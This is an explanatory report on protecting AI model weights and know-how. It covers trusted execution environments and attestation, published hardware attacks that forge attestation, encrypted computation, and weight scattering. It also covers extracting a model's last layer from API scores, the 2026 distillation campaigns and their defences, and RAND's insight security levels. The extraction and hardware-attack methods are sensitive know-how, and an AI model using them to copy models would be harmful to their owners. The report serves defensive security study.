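The triage server must decrypt its weights before using them. To score a patient, the processor multiplies each weight by a number such as the patient's heart rate and adds up the results. It cannot do this with weights encrypted in the usual way, because a good cipher leaves no simple relation between a number and its encrypted form. If the processor multiplied an encrypted weight by 4 and decrypted the answer, it would get a meaningless number.

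*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that a server normally copies a language model's weights once at the start into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. The weights then stay there unchanged through millions of requests, so an attacker who fails to read them one day can try again the next.

The owner can run the model in hardware that shuts out everyone else on the machine, use encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted data, or scatter the weights around memory so that a thief cannot easily reassemble them.

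### Trusted execution environments

Confidential computing relies on a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor prevents everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the administrator, from reading or changing this area. It also encrypts data on the way out to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so someone who reads the chips directly finds only encrypted data. Inside the processor, calculations run on decrypted data, which is why a TEE is fast.

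Intel's SGX protects a single program, while its TDX protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that TDX is much easier to use than SGX because existing software runs in it with few changes. But the model's owner has to trust everything inside the virtual machine. A bug in its operating system could expose the weights even if the hardware worked perfectly.

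GPUs have weaker protection. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode that works with a TEE on the server's main processor and encrypts data passing between the two chips. But the H100 does not encrypt its own memory, which holds the weights nearly all the time. It only controls which software may read them. Chrapek and colleagues say that its successor, the B100, does encrypt this memory, although they could not rent one to test. Jain and colleagues say that neither generation does, because decrypting weights for every calculation would slow the chip too much. Unless Nvidia can show otherwise, a buyer should assume that someone who can probe the chip can read the memory.

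Isolation is of little use to the triage model's supplier unless the supplier can check that the hospital's server has it. Attestation makes this check possible. The server's chip computes a hash of the software starting up and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The supplier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version it approved. A match shows that the server is running the approved software, but that software may still have bugs.

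### The Weight Custody Manifest

The supplier can then withhold the decryption key until it has seen a satisfactory report. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it as a response to customers who want to run valuable models on servers they control. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE said it "protects the model from the customer".

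When a protected program starts, it asks a key broker for a challenge, a value that the broker will accept only once. The processor, and the GPU if the model's owner requires it, produces signed evidence that links the challenge, a hash of the running software and an encryption key made for this launch. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that the certificates behind them have not been revoked, and that the evidence is fresh. The challenge prevents an attacker from reusing earlier evidence from an uncompromised machine. The broker sends the model's decryption key only if everything matches the owner's conditions, and encrypts it so that only this program can open it.

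OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Passing the 91 public checks shows only that the code follows the protocol's logic, because the checks use made-up certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process, with a placeholder instead of a real key. To find out whether a particular server protects the weights, the owner has to run a separate test on that server.

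A system like this helps protect the hospital against tampering, the attack it fears most, because an intruder who took over the server's operating system could not alter the weights inside the TEE. But it also creates a new way for triage to fail. If a routine update changed the software's hash, the broker would refuse to release the key and the model would not restart. The owner can also withdraw access later. The hospital's contract should therefore require the supplier to approve updates before anyone installs them, and should limit the supplier's right to cut the hospital off. Even then, no TEE can guarantee availability, because whoever runs the server can shut it down.

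Another weakness of attestation is that data may go to a different server from the one the user checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to Transport Layer Security. His team found that an attacker could divert a connection so that the user checks a genuine server's report but encrypts data for a compromised server. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. In September 2026, the Internet-Draft *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026) still listed products from Meta and Edgeless Systems as vulnerable.

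The Weight Custody Manifest uses a different exchange, with an encryption key made for each launch, presumably to stop such diversions. A model's owner would learn more from an independent analysis of that step than from the 91 checks.

### What a TEE costs

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2, an open-weight language model from Meta, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two Intel servers. They compared four set-ups: directly on the server, in an ordinary virtual machine, in TDX and in SGX. They measured how much text the model produced per second and how long each token, or piece of a word, took to appear.

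On a single processor, SGX reduced performance by about 5 to 6% and TDX by about 6 to 11%. Much of the TDX slowdown came from running in a virtual machine, which reduced performance by 2 to 5% even without security features. Results were similar for five other small models.

Performance fell further when the model used two processors. The overhead was then 12 to 24% for TDX and as much as 230% for SGX, mainly because SGX's software placed data in memory far from the processor that needed it. The 70-billion-parameter model did not fit in one processor's memory, and on two it missed the study's target of 200 milliseconds per word, which is roughly human reading speed.

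On a rented H100 running the smallest model, confidential mode reduced the amount of text generated per second by 4 to 8%, and by less when the GPU handled more requests at once. The slowdown is small partly because the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted. With few simultaneous requests, the H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a TEE on an ordinary processor, but the difference disappeared at 128 requests.

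Intel supported the study and supplied hardware, but some of the results are unflattering to its products. The size of the models is a bigger limitation. A frontier model runs on many GPUs, and Chrapek and colleagues cite a transfer rate of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential GPU machines, compared with 40 between ordinary ones. The 4 to 8% figure therefore applies to a model that fits on one chip, such as the triage model, and could be far too low for a model that needs hundreds.

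Small devices need a different design because they may have to start offline, when they cannot ask a remote broker for a key. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) used Arm TrustZone, which divides a device's processor into a normal world and a secure one. Before shipping the device, the supplier burns a secret into fuses on the chip that only the secure world can read. The normal world receives the encrypted model and passes it to the secure world, which checks its signature, derives the key from the secret, decrypts the model and runs it.

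To avoid rewriting each model for TrustZone, the researchers compiled models to WebAssembly, a portable program format. On an Nvidia Jetson board, their system had 22% more overhead than a program rewritten by hand, and unmodified models took 6% longer to produce an answer. The test models recognised handwritten digits and objects in photographs. A language model would be much harder to run this way because programs in TrustZone's secure world have little memory and can use only one processor core at a time.

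This would suit the hospital's isolated server better than a remote broker, and it might help some of the phone app developers who told Sun and colleagues that they had no practical way to protect their models. However, Vandenberghe and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the device's software but cannot tamper with its hardware, and someone who owns the device can do both.

### Attacks on the hardware

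Researchers have broken the main server TEEs repeatedly since 2025. Several of these attacks, including *TEE.fail* and *Battering RAM* (both 2025), used an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes both to how the processor encrypts memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can learn from repetition. Fixing this requires changing the chip.

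In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged attestation reports on Intel TDX by exploiting a different gap. Server TEEs keep memory secret but do not check that it is up to date, so a processor can accept old data as new.

Other attacks need no physical access. *Fabricked*, an attack from ETH Zurich, let a malicious cloud operator read and change the memory of AMD-protected virtual machines, and succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a second software attack with similar results. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract a secret from which an older AMD chip derives the key that signs its attestation reports.

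| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| *TEE.fail* (2025) | Physical access to the memory slots | Extracted a key behind Intel's attestation and reopened a known leak on AMD |
| *Battering RAM* (2025) | Physical access to the memory slots | Extracted secrets from protected memory |
| *Fabricked* (April 2026) | Control of the server's firmware | Read and changed protected memory on AMD and forged attestation |
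| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) | Software only | Extracted a root secret from an older AMD chip |
| *DDRop* (September 2026) | Control of the server's software and brief physical access | Took full control of virtual machines on Intel TDX and forged attestation, with more limited effects on AMD |
| *Mior* (September 2026) | Software only | Read and changed protected memory on AMD and forged attestation |

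AMD acknowledged *Fabricked* and issued firmware updates. Intel and AMD both accepted the *DDRop* findings but said physical attacks fall outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. A simple software patch would not fix *DDRop*.

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which is reasonable for a large cloud provider. *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres resist these attacks better because the attacker has to install a device on the machine. The exclusion is a poor fit for the Weight Custody Manifest, which is supposed to protect a model from the customer even when the server is in the customer's own building. A dishonest customer there has full physical access to the machine. The *DDRop* interposer costs less than $200, and the researchers have published its design. Even the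 amateurs in RAND's lowest category could afford one, though building and using it still takes skill.

Forged attestation is especially serious because the key-release process depends on attestation being genuine. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature does not show whether the key behind it is authorised or was extracted from the hardware by an attacker. A broker that received a good forgery would send the decryption key to the attacker. An owner worried about theft should therefore also ask where the machine is and who can open its case, and should not put its most valuable model in a customer's server room with only attestation to protect it.

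### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, the supplier does not have to trust the server's hardware, because the server never decrypts the weights. Suppose a triage model has only two weights, 3 and 2, which the supplier wants to keep secret. The hospital can see its own inputs, 4 and 5. The score is 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22.

An additive scheme lets the hospital calculate this without seeing the 3 or the 2. In one such scheme, which Pascal Paillier published in 1999, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of the sum of the originals. Multiplying four copies of an encrypted number, which is the same as raising it to the fourth power, therefore gives an encryption of four times the original.

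Using an example key that is far too small to be secure, the supplier might encrypt 3 as 683 and 2 as 222. The hospital calculates 683⁴ × 222⁵, divides by 1,225, which is part of the public key, and keeps the remainder, 47. The supplier decrypts 47 with its secret key and gets 22.

The hospital now needs the supplier's help to read every score. This would work badly for triage, because the scores would stop whenever the connection failed. The hospital could also soon work out the weights. If the supplier returns the decrypted score, the hospital can enter 1 and 0 as its inputs and receive 3, the first weight.

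Chrapek and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption also does not protect integrity. Anyone handling the encrypted score could double it without knowing its value.

Besides weighted sums, a neural network applies a non-linear step between its layers, often one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without such steps, the layers would collapse into a single weighted sum. An additive scheme cannot carry out this step, because the server would have to know whether an encrypted number is negative. More powerful schemes can also multiply encrypted numbers, so they can approximate the step with a long series of multiplications and additions. But each multiplication adds noise to the encrypted result, and the server has to keep running a slow procedure to reduce the noise before it makes the answer unreadable. A large model repeats this process for millions of numbers per word.

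Multiparty computation divides the work among several servers whose operators do not trust each other. The supplier could split the weight 3 into 10 and −7, and the weight 2 into 6 and −4. For the inputs 4 and 5, one server uses 10 and 6 to calculate 10 × 4 + 6 × 5 = 70, and the other uses −7 and −4 to calculate −7 × 4 − 4 × 5 = −48. The two results add up to 22, the same as 3 × 4 + 2 × 5. Real systems choose the pieces at random from a huge range, so neither piece alone reveals the weight. But if the two operators share their pieces, they can recover every weight. Although weighted sums take little work here too, non-linear steps require the servers to exchange many messages.

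Chrapek and colleagues put the overhead of homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times. At that rate, an answer that normally takes one second would take nearly three hours. They cite earlier systems that needed minutes to classify a single image with a small network, and say that multiparty computation has similar practical problems. They did not measure either method themselves, and 10,000 is an upper limit, so some calculations will have much less overhead. A triage score computed as one weighted sum of a dozen fields, for example, would be quick enough. The overhead depends on the size and structure of the model, regardless of how critical its use is. The strongest cryptographic protection is therefore least practical for frontier models, which a thief would most want to copy.

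### Scattering the weights: CloakLM

In June 2026, Jain and colleagues took an approach that needs fewer resources. Their software CloakLM leaves the weights unencrypted in the GPU's memory but hides how they fit together. Programs that serve language models usually place each layer in one continuous stretch of memory, in order, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out where the layers begin and end. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters them across memory in 2-megabyte pieces, and can reshuffle the pieces while the model runs. It also fills the connection between the GPU and the rest of the server with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying data over it.

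The researchers tested CloakLM against a known attack that copies a GPU's memory from outside the system that serves the model. Without CloakLM, they reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. With it, they could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in the same time. CloakLM's extra traffic also increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

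A second attack, which monitors traffic between the chips, was tested only in emulation and on a small image classifier. The stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing between two classes.

CloakLM adds little overhead. Loading took about 9 seconds longer for an 8-billion-parameter model and about 36 seconds longer for a 30-billion-parameter model. Shuffling took roughly 1.5 seconds per GPU. CloakLM caused no measured slowdown between shuffles, and reshuffling once every 1,500 steps did not noticeably affect overall performance.

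Its guarantee is much weaker than that of encryption, because the attacker gets all the weights, only in thousands of pieces and out of order. The researchers tried to reassemble them by testing different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. A cleverer attacker might look for numerical patterns that show which pieces belong together. If the model was adapted from an open-weight one, the attacker could use the published original as a guide to the correct order.

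Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and call their goal "cost imposition, not secrecy". They also say that CloakLM succeeds if reassembling the model costs more than training an equivalent one, but an eight-hour test cannot show that, because training a leading model takes months. They assume that no attacker controls the server's operating system or drivers, since anyone who does can look up where each piece is. CloakLM would therefore not protect the supplier's model from a dishonest hospital administrator. It could be useful on rented GPUs as an extra layer of protection for the unencrypted memory that confidential computing may leave exposed.

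### Which protection is worth building?

| Method | What it guarantees | Cost | Whom the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | Other software on the machine cannot read or alter the weights, as long as the hardware holds | About 4 to 11% for a small model on one chip, and more across several | The chip maker, the software inside the TEE, and whoever can open the server |
| Homomorphic encryption | The server cannot read the weights, but it can alter results | Up to 10,000 times slower | Whoever holds the secret key |
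| Multiparty computation | No single server can read the weights | Impractical for large models | Enough of the operators not to conspire |
| CloakLM | Memory copied from outside is hard to reassemble | Seconds at loading and almost nothing afterwards | The server's operating system, drivers and administrator |

For a large model in a guarded data centre, a TEE is the only one of these methods that offers real secrecy with acceptable overhead. Many specialists seem to agree. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) is an agenda based on consultations with more than 20 experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance for AI security, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, better sharing of information about incidents, and permission systems for AI agents.

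Neither confidential computing nor the more ambitious hardware ranked eighth made the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also reflected the effort required and how much others were already doing. Only 14 people took part in the workshop that scored the priorities, so small differences in rank mean little. Some of the agenda's authors disclose that they also work for a company that sells security testing. This is more relevant to the agenda's calls for audits and testing than to its view of TEEs.

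The agenda suggests that the technology has advanced since 2024, when RAND judged it unready for production. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it into the services that run their models. But Gekker and colleagues still see a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Manufacturers have no common standard for attestation reports, and most of the work so far protects models while they answer queries rather than during training.

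The experts' eighth priority was a tamper-proof *secure weight module*, a device that would store the weights and do all the calculations inside a sealed enclosure. According to Gekker and colleagues, even the best TEE relies on dozens of components, and an attacker who breaks any one of them may reach the weights. The module would have no operating system and accept only a few commands, such as a request to run the model on some input. Engineers would have far less to check and might be able to prove mathematically that parts of the design are secure.

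Nobody has built such a module for a large model. It would need something close to a full GPU inside the enclosure, and firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against the strongest states would take 18 months to four years. The complete module is probably several years away, so it matters mainly to developers planning how to protect the most capable models. Even a perfect one would have to answer queries, and Gekker and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the answers to train a working imitation of the model.

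## What can be taken without breaking the encryption?

Encryption and protected hardware guard the file that holds a model's weights. They cannot guard the model's answers, which customers have to read, or what the developer's staff know. An attacker who learns enough from the answers or the staff may not need the file.

### Recovering weights from answers

Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers to queries. This is easy for a simple weighted sum, such as the two-weight triage model, but much harder for larger models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) traces research on the problem to a 2016 paper led by Florian Tramèr, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

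Some attackers want accuracy, meaning a copy of the model that does a particular job about as well as the original. Others want fidelity, meaning a copy that gives the same answer to every input. Before 2024, high-fidelity attacks worked only on small, simple networks. One method was to change an input very slightly and measure how the output changed. This is impractical with a language model because its input is text, and words can't be changed by tiny amounts.

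Carlini and colleagues got further by starting with the last layer. Before a language model produces each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It calculates these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state, by a matrix of weights. In one of the Llama models they tested, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the matrix has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Because all 32,000 scores come from only 4,096 numbers, they follow a pattern that an outsider can find.

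Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three words and a hidden state of two numbers, *a* and *b*. The first word's score is *a*, the second's is *b*, and the third's is 2*a* + *b*. An outsider sees only the scores. One prompt gives 4, 5 and 13, another gives 1, 2 and 4, and a third gives 6, 1 and 13. Each time, the third score is twice the first plus the second. If the outsider plotted each prompt's scores as a point in three-dimensional space, all the points would lie on one plane, however many prompts they tried. A plane has two dimensions, so the outsider can conclude that the hidden state contains two numbers.

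With a real model, the attacker collects the scores for more prompts than the hidden state has numbers, then uses a standard procedure called singular value decomposition to count how many independent directions the scores fill. For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model, the count rose with each query and stopped at 2,048, the true width of the hidden state. For GPT-2 Small, the attack gave 757 instead of the official 768, and the researchers found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

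The same calculation recovers the weights of the last layer, but not exactly. In the toy model, the outsider cannot tell whether the two hidden numbers are *a* and *b* or *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* with the weights adjusted to match. In general, the attacker obtains the true matrix multiplied by an unknown square matrix, and Carlini and colleagues prove that, for models of this kind, an attacker cannot determine that second matrix from the scores alone.

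Commercial services did not show customers all the scores, but some showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the score of any token. The researchers could reconstruct the whole list of scores by raising a few tokens at a time into the top five.

OpenAI allowed the researchers to try this on five of its models. Recovering the last layer cost about $4 for the small model ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of the more capable gpt-3.5-turbo, they measured only the width of the hidden state, which cost $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. The paper's abstract gives only the lower estimate. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish those for gpt-3.5-turbo.

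The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-weight Llama model, which has a vocabulary of 32,000, it holds about 131 million weights, or roughly 2% of the total. In the 65-billion version, it holds about 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach the layers behind it, because the non-linear steps between layers destroy the pattern. They also see no immediate practical use for what they took. Still, the width gives a clue to a model's total size, which OpenAI was trying to keep secret. The attack used only two features that the company had added for its customers' convenience.

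OpenAI and Google both changed their services after the researchers warned them. Carlini and colleagues list changes that help, each with a drawback. Removing customers' control over the scores stops the attack but breaks programs that use this control to keep a model's output within set limits. A service could instead refuse requests that both adjust scores and ask for probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding enough random noise to the scores would also work, but could make the model less useful.

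### The distillation campaigns of 2026

An attacker who only needs accuracy can use a simpler method, distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). The student ends up with different weights but learns to behave like the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model against the competitor's terms. Such companies most want the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, because a student trained on the steps can learn the method as well as the result.

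In February 2026 three US developers complained of distillation within two weeks. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of it in a memo to a congressional committee, and Google reported that it had disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax allegedly accounted for 13 million of these and DeepSeek for 150,000.

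The alleged numbers grew over the year. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of secretly using Claude and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The same month, three US agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Anthropic also accused five of the six.

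Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the users Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's Kimi. If this is true, such a supplier could pass a hospital's patient notes to a third company in another country without any break-in.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, shared payment methods, and details of requests that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that when a new Claude model launched, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is the right kind of evidence, but outsiders have only Anthropic's description of it. *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, an IBTimes UK article about later allegations,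 points out that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data, and that similar answers from two models do not prove that one learned from the other.

Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation. The Chinese embassy called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. After an earlier accusation against Alibaba, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted an expert who called the charge an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. The expert, Tian Feng, used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Helen Toner (2026), who studies AI competition between the US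 and China, however, told the US Senate that there is strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies. She sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, so she is not a complete outsider either, but she does not work for any of the accusers.

Large distillation campaigns probably took place, since several developers and the US government describe much the same behaviour, and distillation is cheap and well understood. It is less clear how much the campaigns achieved. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and uses this claim to argue for restrictions on chip exports, which it has long supported. But the number of exchanges does not show what a student model learned from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure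 how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. To measure the effect on one model, its developer would have to train it with and without the disputed data and publish the comparison.

The White House's Michael Kratsios has argued that developers who rely on distillation are building on "fragile foundations", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, what they get from distillation is less valuable than the weights themselves.

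### What slows distillation down?

Judging by the alleged figures, limiting how many queries each account can send does little on its own. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts averages fewer than 700 per account. On the busiest day of the alleged Alibaba campaign, nearly three million exchanges came from a little over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each. A programmer who uses Claude through an automated coding tool could plausibly send hundreds of requests in a day, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaign would also stop some paying customers. The attackers could also get round a limit by opening more accounts. Anthropic describes one network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests.

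A provider therefore has to look for patterns across accounts. A single request for a careful data analysis is innocent, but tens of thousands of near-identical ones from hundreds of accounts, all on the same narrow skill, probably are not. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues foresaw two problems: pooling every customer's queries creates a privacy risk, and attackers have often evaded systems that look for malicious queries.

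The other option is to reveal less in each answer, mainly by hiding the reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* describes the methods. A classifier, a program that sorts requests, blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. New accounts can no longer edit Claude's earlier turns in a conversation. Anthropic tightens the limits on anyone who keeps trying, and since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks.

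The filters reportedly cause little disruption for honest customers. Anthropic says they wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, although some developers had to update their software. It also says it turned away significant revenue from distillers, which a smaller company might find harder to do.

This is the best evidence so far that such defences work, but it is still weak. Anthropic made the measurement itself and calls the evidence early. It can count only the distillers it has noticed, so an undetected campaign would make the results look better than they are. The reduction applies to Claude's reasoning, and a competitor can still train on the final answers. Anthropic admits it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences.

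Some distillers may also have switched to other models. Anthropic says Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up on Anthropic's Fable 5 because the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and one from another company. IBTimes UK relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. Nobody has verified this. But a developer that protects only its newest model should expect attackers to try the previous one, and one company's stronger defences may partly shift attacks to other companies.

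A model is more exposed to distillation the more strangers can query it and the more they could learn by doing so. The hospital's triage server responds only to queries from the queue software, so an advertising assistant open to the public may be more exposed, even though triage is far more critical.

### Ideas are harder to guard than files

Some attackers don't go through the model at all. In testimony to a House committee, Yusuf Mahmood listed distillation alongside the "perennial methods" of economic theft and espionage. In a recent example from Axios, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

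The most thorough study of how to protect this kind of knowledge is by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (RAND, July 2026). They call such know-how "algorithmic insights" and divide it into insights about training a model (such as a new architecture or a better way to filter data), improving it after its main training, and running it cheaply or well. They exclude weights, raw data and anything already public.

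Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a thief would need about 22 hours to copy a terabyte of weights, and a company can watch for a transfer of that size or slow it down. But an insight can be small enough to explain in a short conversation. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, is one of the most valuable ideas in the field, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a company cannot rely on protecting only a few obviously valuable insights.

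How exposed an insight is depends on more than size. An insight that fifty engineers need for their work is more exposed than one that three people know. Some insights are also visible from outside. For example, anyone who uses the product can see that it reasons before answering, while a small change to the training procedure may be undetectable.

The study lists 44 *attack vectors*, or ways of obtaining insights. RAND had already identified 38 of them in its work on weights. The six new ones are:

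- approaching former employees;
- drawing information out of current staff in conversation;
- surveillance from outside the building;
- surveillance from inside it;
- looking over somebody's shoulder at a screen;
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it knows.

Most of these methods would work poorly for stealing a terabyte of model weights. They work for insights because people can understand an insight and repeat it.

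The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about people, and much of this worry was about accidents. A researcher can leak an insight by saying too much at a conference, even if no attacker breaks a rule. Software can also leak secrets by accident. If a company gives its AI coding assistant access to all of its code, the assistant may reveal one team's secret to an engineer on another team while answering an ordinary question. Encrypting the stored code would not prevent this, because the assistant has permission to read it.

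Twenty experts took part in the study, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. They judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well each set of protections would stop those attacks. The researchers compared the two sets of judgements to find where the protections were too weak or stronger than necessary, and interviewed eight experts in more depth. The group knew a lot about hardware, espionage and security engineering, but the participant list includes only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety. The study is therefore a better source on how insights leak than on how much preventing leaks would harm research.

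### Five levels for know-how

The study sets out five *insight security levels*, ISL1 to ISL5. Each should stop the attackers in the matching category of RAND's five operational capacities, which range from amateurs to the strongest states. The levels are cumulative and supplement RAND's separate levels for weights. A developer can choose different levels for weights and insights. For example, if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights, it might protect them against state attackers and its insights only against opportunists.

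| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intrusions on important computers, macros switched off by default | Very little |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, security training, exit procedures for departing staff | Little |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names and access lists, no personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour | Noticeable |
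| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, two people present for the most sensitive access, review of publications, remote work only from approved places | Severe |
| ISL5 | No one in more than one top compartment, no remote work on insights, travel restrictions, living quarters on site | Security comes before convenience, even when systems fail |

The experts largely agreed about the lower two levels, which are mostly good practice for any company with trade secrets, but they disagreed about the upper levels. People from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential for defending against states. Each group presumably judged by the attackers it knew best, so an outsider cannot easily tell who is right.

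ISL4 and ISL5 also take years to prepare, since a company cannot quickly build an isolated facility or vet hundreds of researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise companies that might need these levels to start early, and think some of the measures may be impossible without government help.

### Compartments and what they cost

Most of the study's recommendations for the higher levels rely on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Suppose a developer has found a much cheaper way to train models that combines a filter for the training data, a change to the architecture and a new order for the training steps. At ISL2, managers avoid telling the whole company. At ISL3, each of the three parts becomes a compartment with its own list of authorised people, and software enforces the lists. At ISL4, the compartments have separate encryption,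 and even an administrator in one cannot read files in another. At ISL5, if these are top compartments, nobody may belong to two.

The argument for this is that a company cannot stop every leak through people, but it can limit how much each leak reveals. A bribed engineer can sell only one part of the method, and a spy hired onto the data team learns only about data. Fewer laptops and documents also contain the whole method, so an ordinary hacker has fewer places to find it.

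Compartments give less protection to the smallest insights, which are the easiest to leak. An idea that fits in one sentence can't usefully be divided, so the company can only limit who knows it, and some employees need it to do their jobs. Someone also has to put the three parts of the training method together, and that person is still a valuable target for bribery.

The main harm is to the research itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that ISL5 is particularly hard for AI researchers because they often need to combine findings from several areas. If the data team cannot discuss its filter with the architecture team, they may never notice that their changes interfere. Two teams might also spend months on the same dead end. Mistakes, including those that make a model unsafe, probably last longer when fewer people can check the work.

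Under ISL4, the company also reviews what its researchers publish and has a policy on what they post on social media. Some researchers will leave for places where they can publish, and former employees are one of the 44 routes. The experts in the study did not dispute that strong protection is burdensome or that stopping strong attackers requires it. They disagreed about whether it is worth the burden for a particular company, which depends on what that company knows.

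Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately take no position on which insights a developer should keep secret. Some choices are fairly easy. If the triage model's supplier discovers a better way to handle missing blood pressure readings, publishing the method would let other hospitals use it and find its faults, and a thief would gain almost nothing by stealing it first. The supplier may also have a legal duty to explain how the model works. There would be a strong case for keeping an insight secret if it made biological weapons much easier to develop, even if its discoverer had no commercial interest in it.

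### Would rivals find it anyway?

A common objection to this effort is that rivals soon rediscover most insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly accept this. They describe an insight's *shelf life* as the time before others discover it independently or something better replaces it, and say it can last from weeks to years. They do not estimate what the theft of a particular insight would cost.

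One estimate is that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. If a developer finds a technique that halves it in one step, a rival progressing at the average rate would reach the same efficiency in about eight months, even without discovering that technique. Stealing it would save the rival roughly eight months. That time may be worth a great deal in a commercial race, but it does not obviously justify making researchers live on site.

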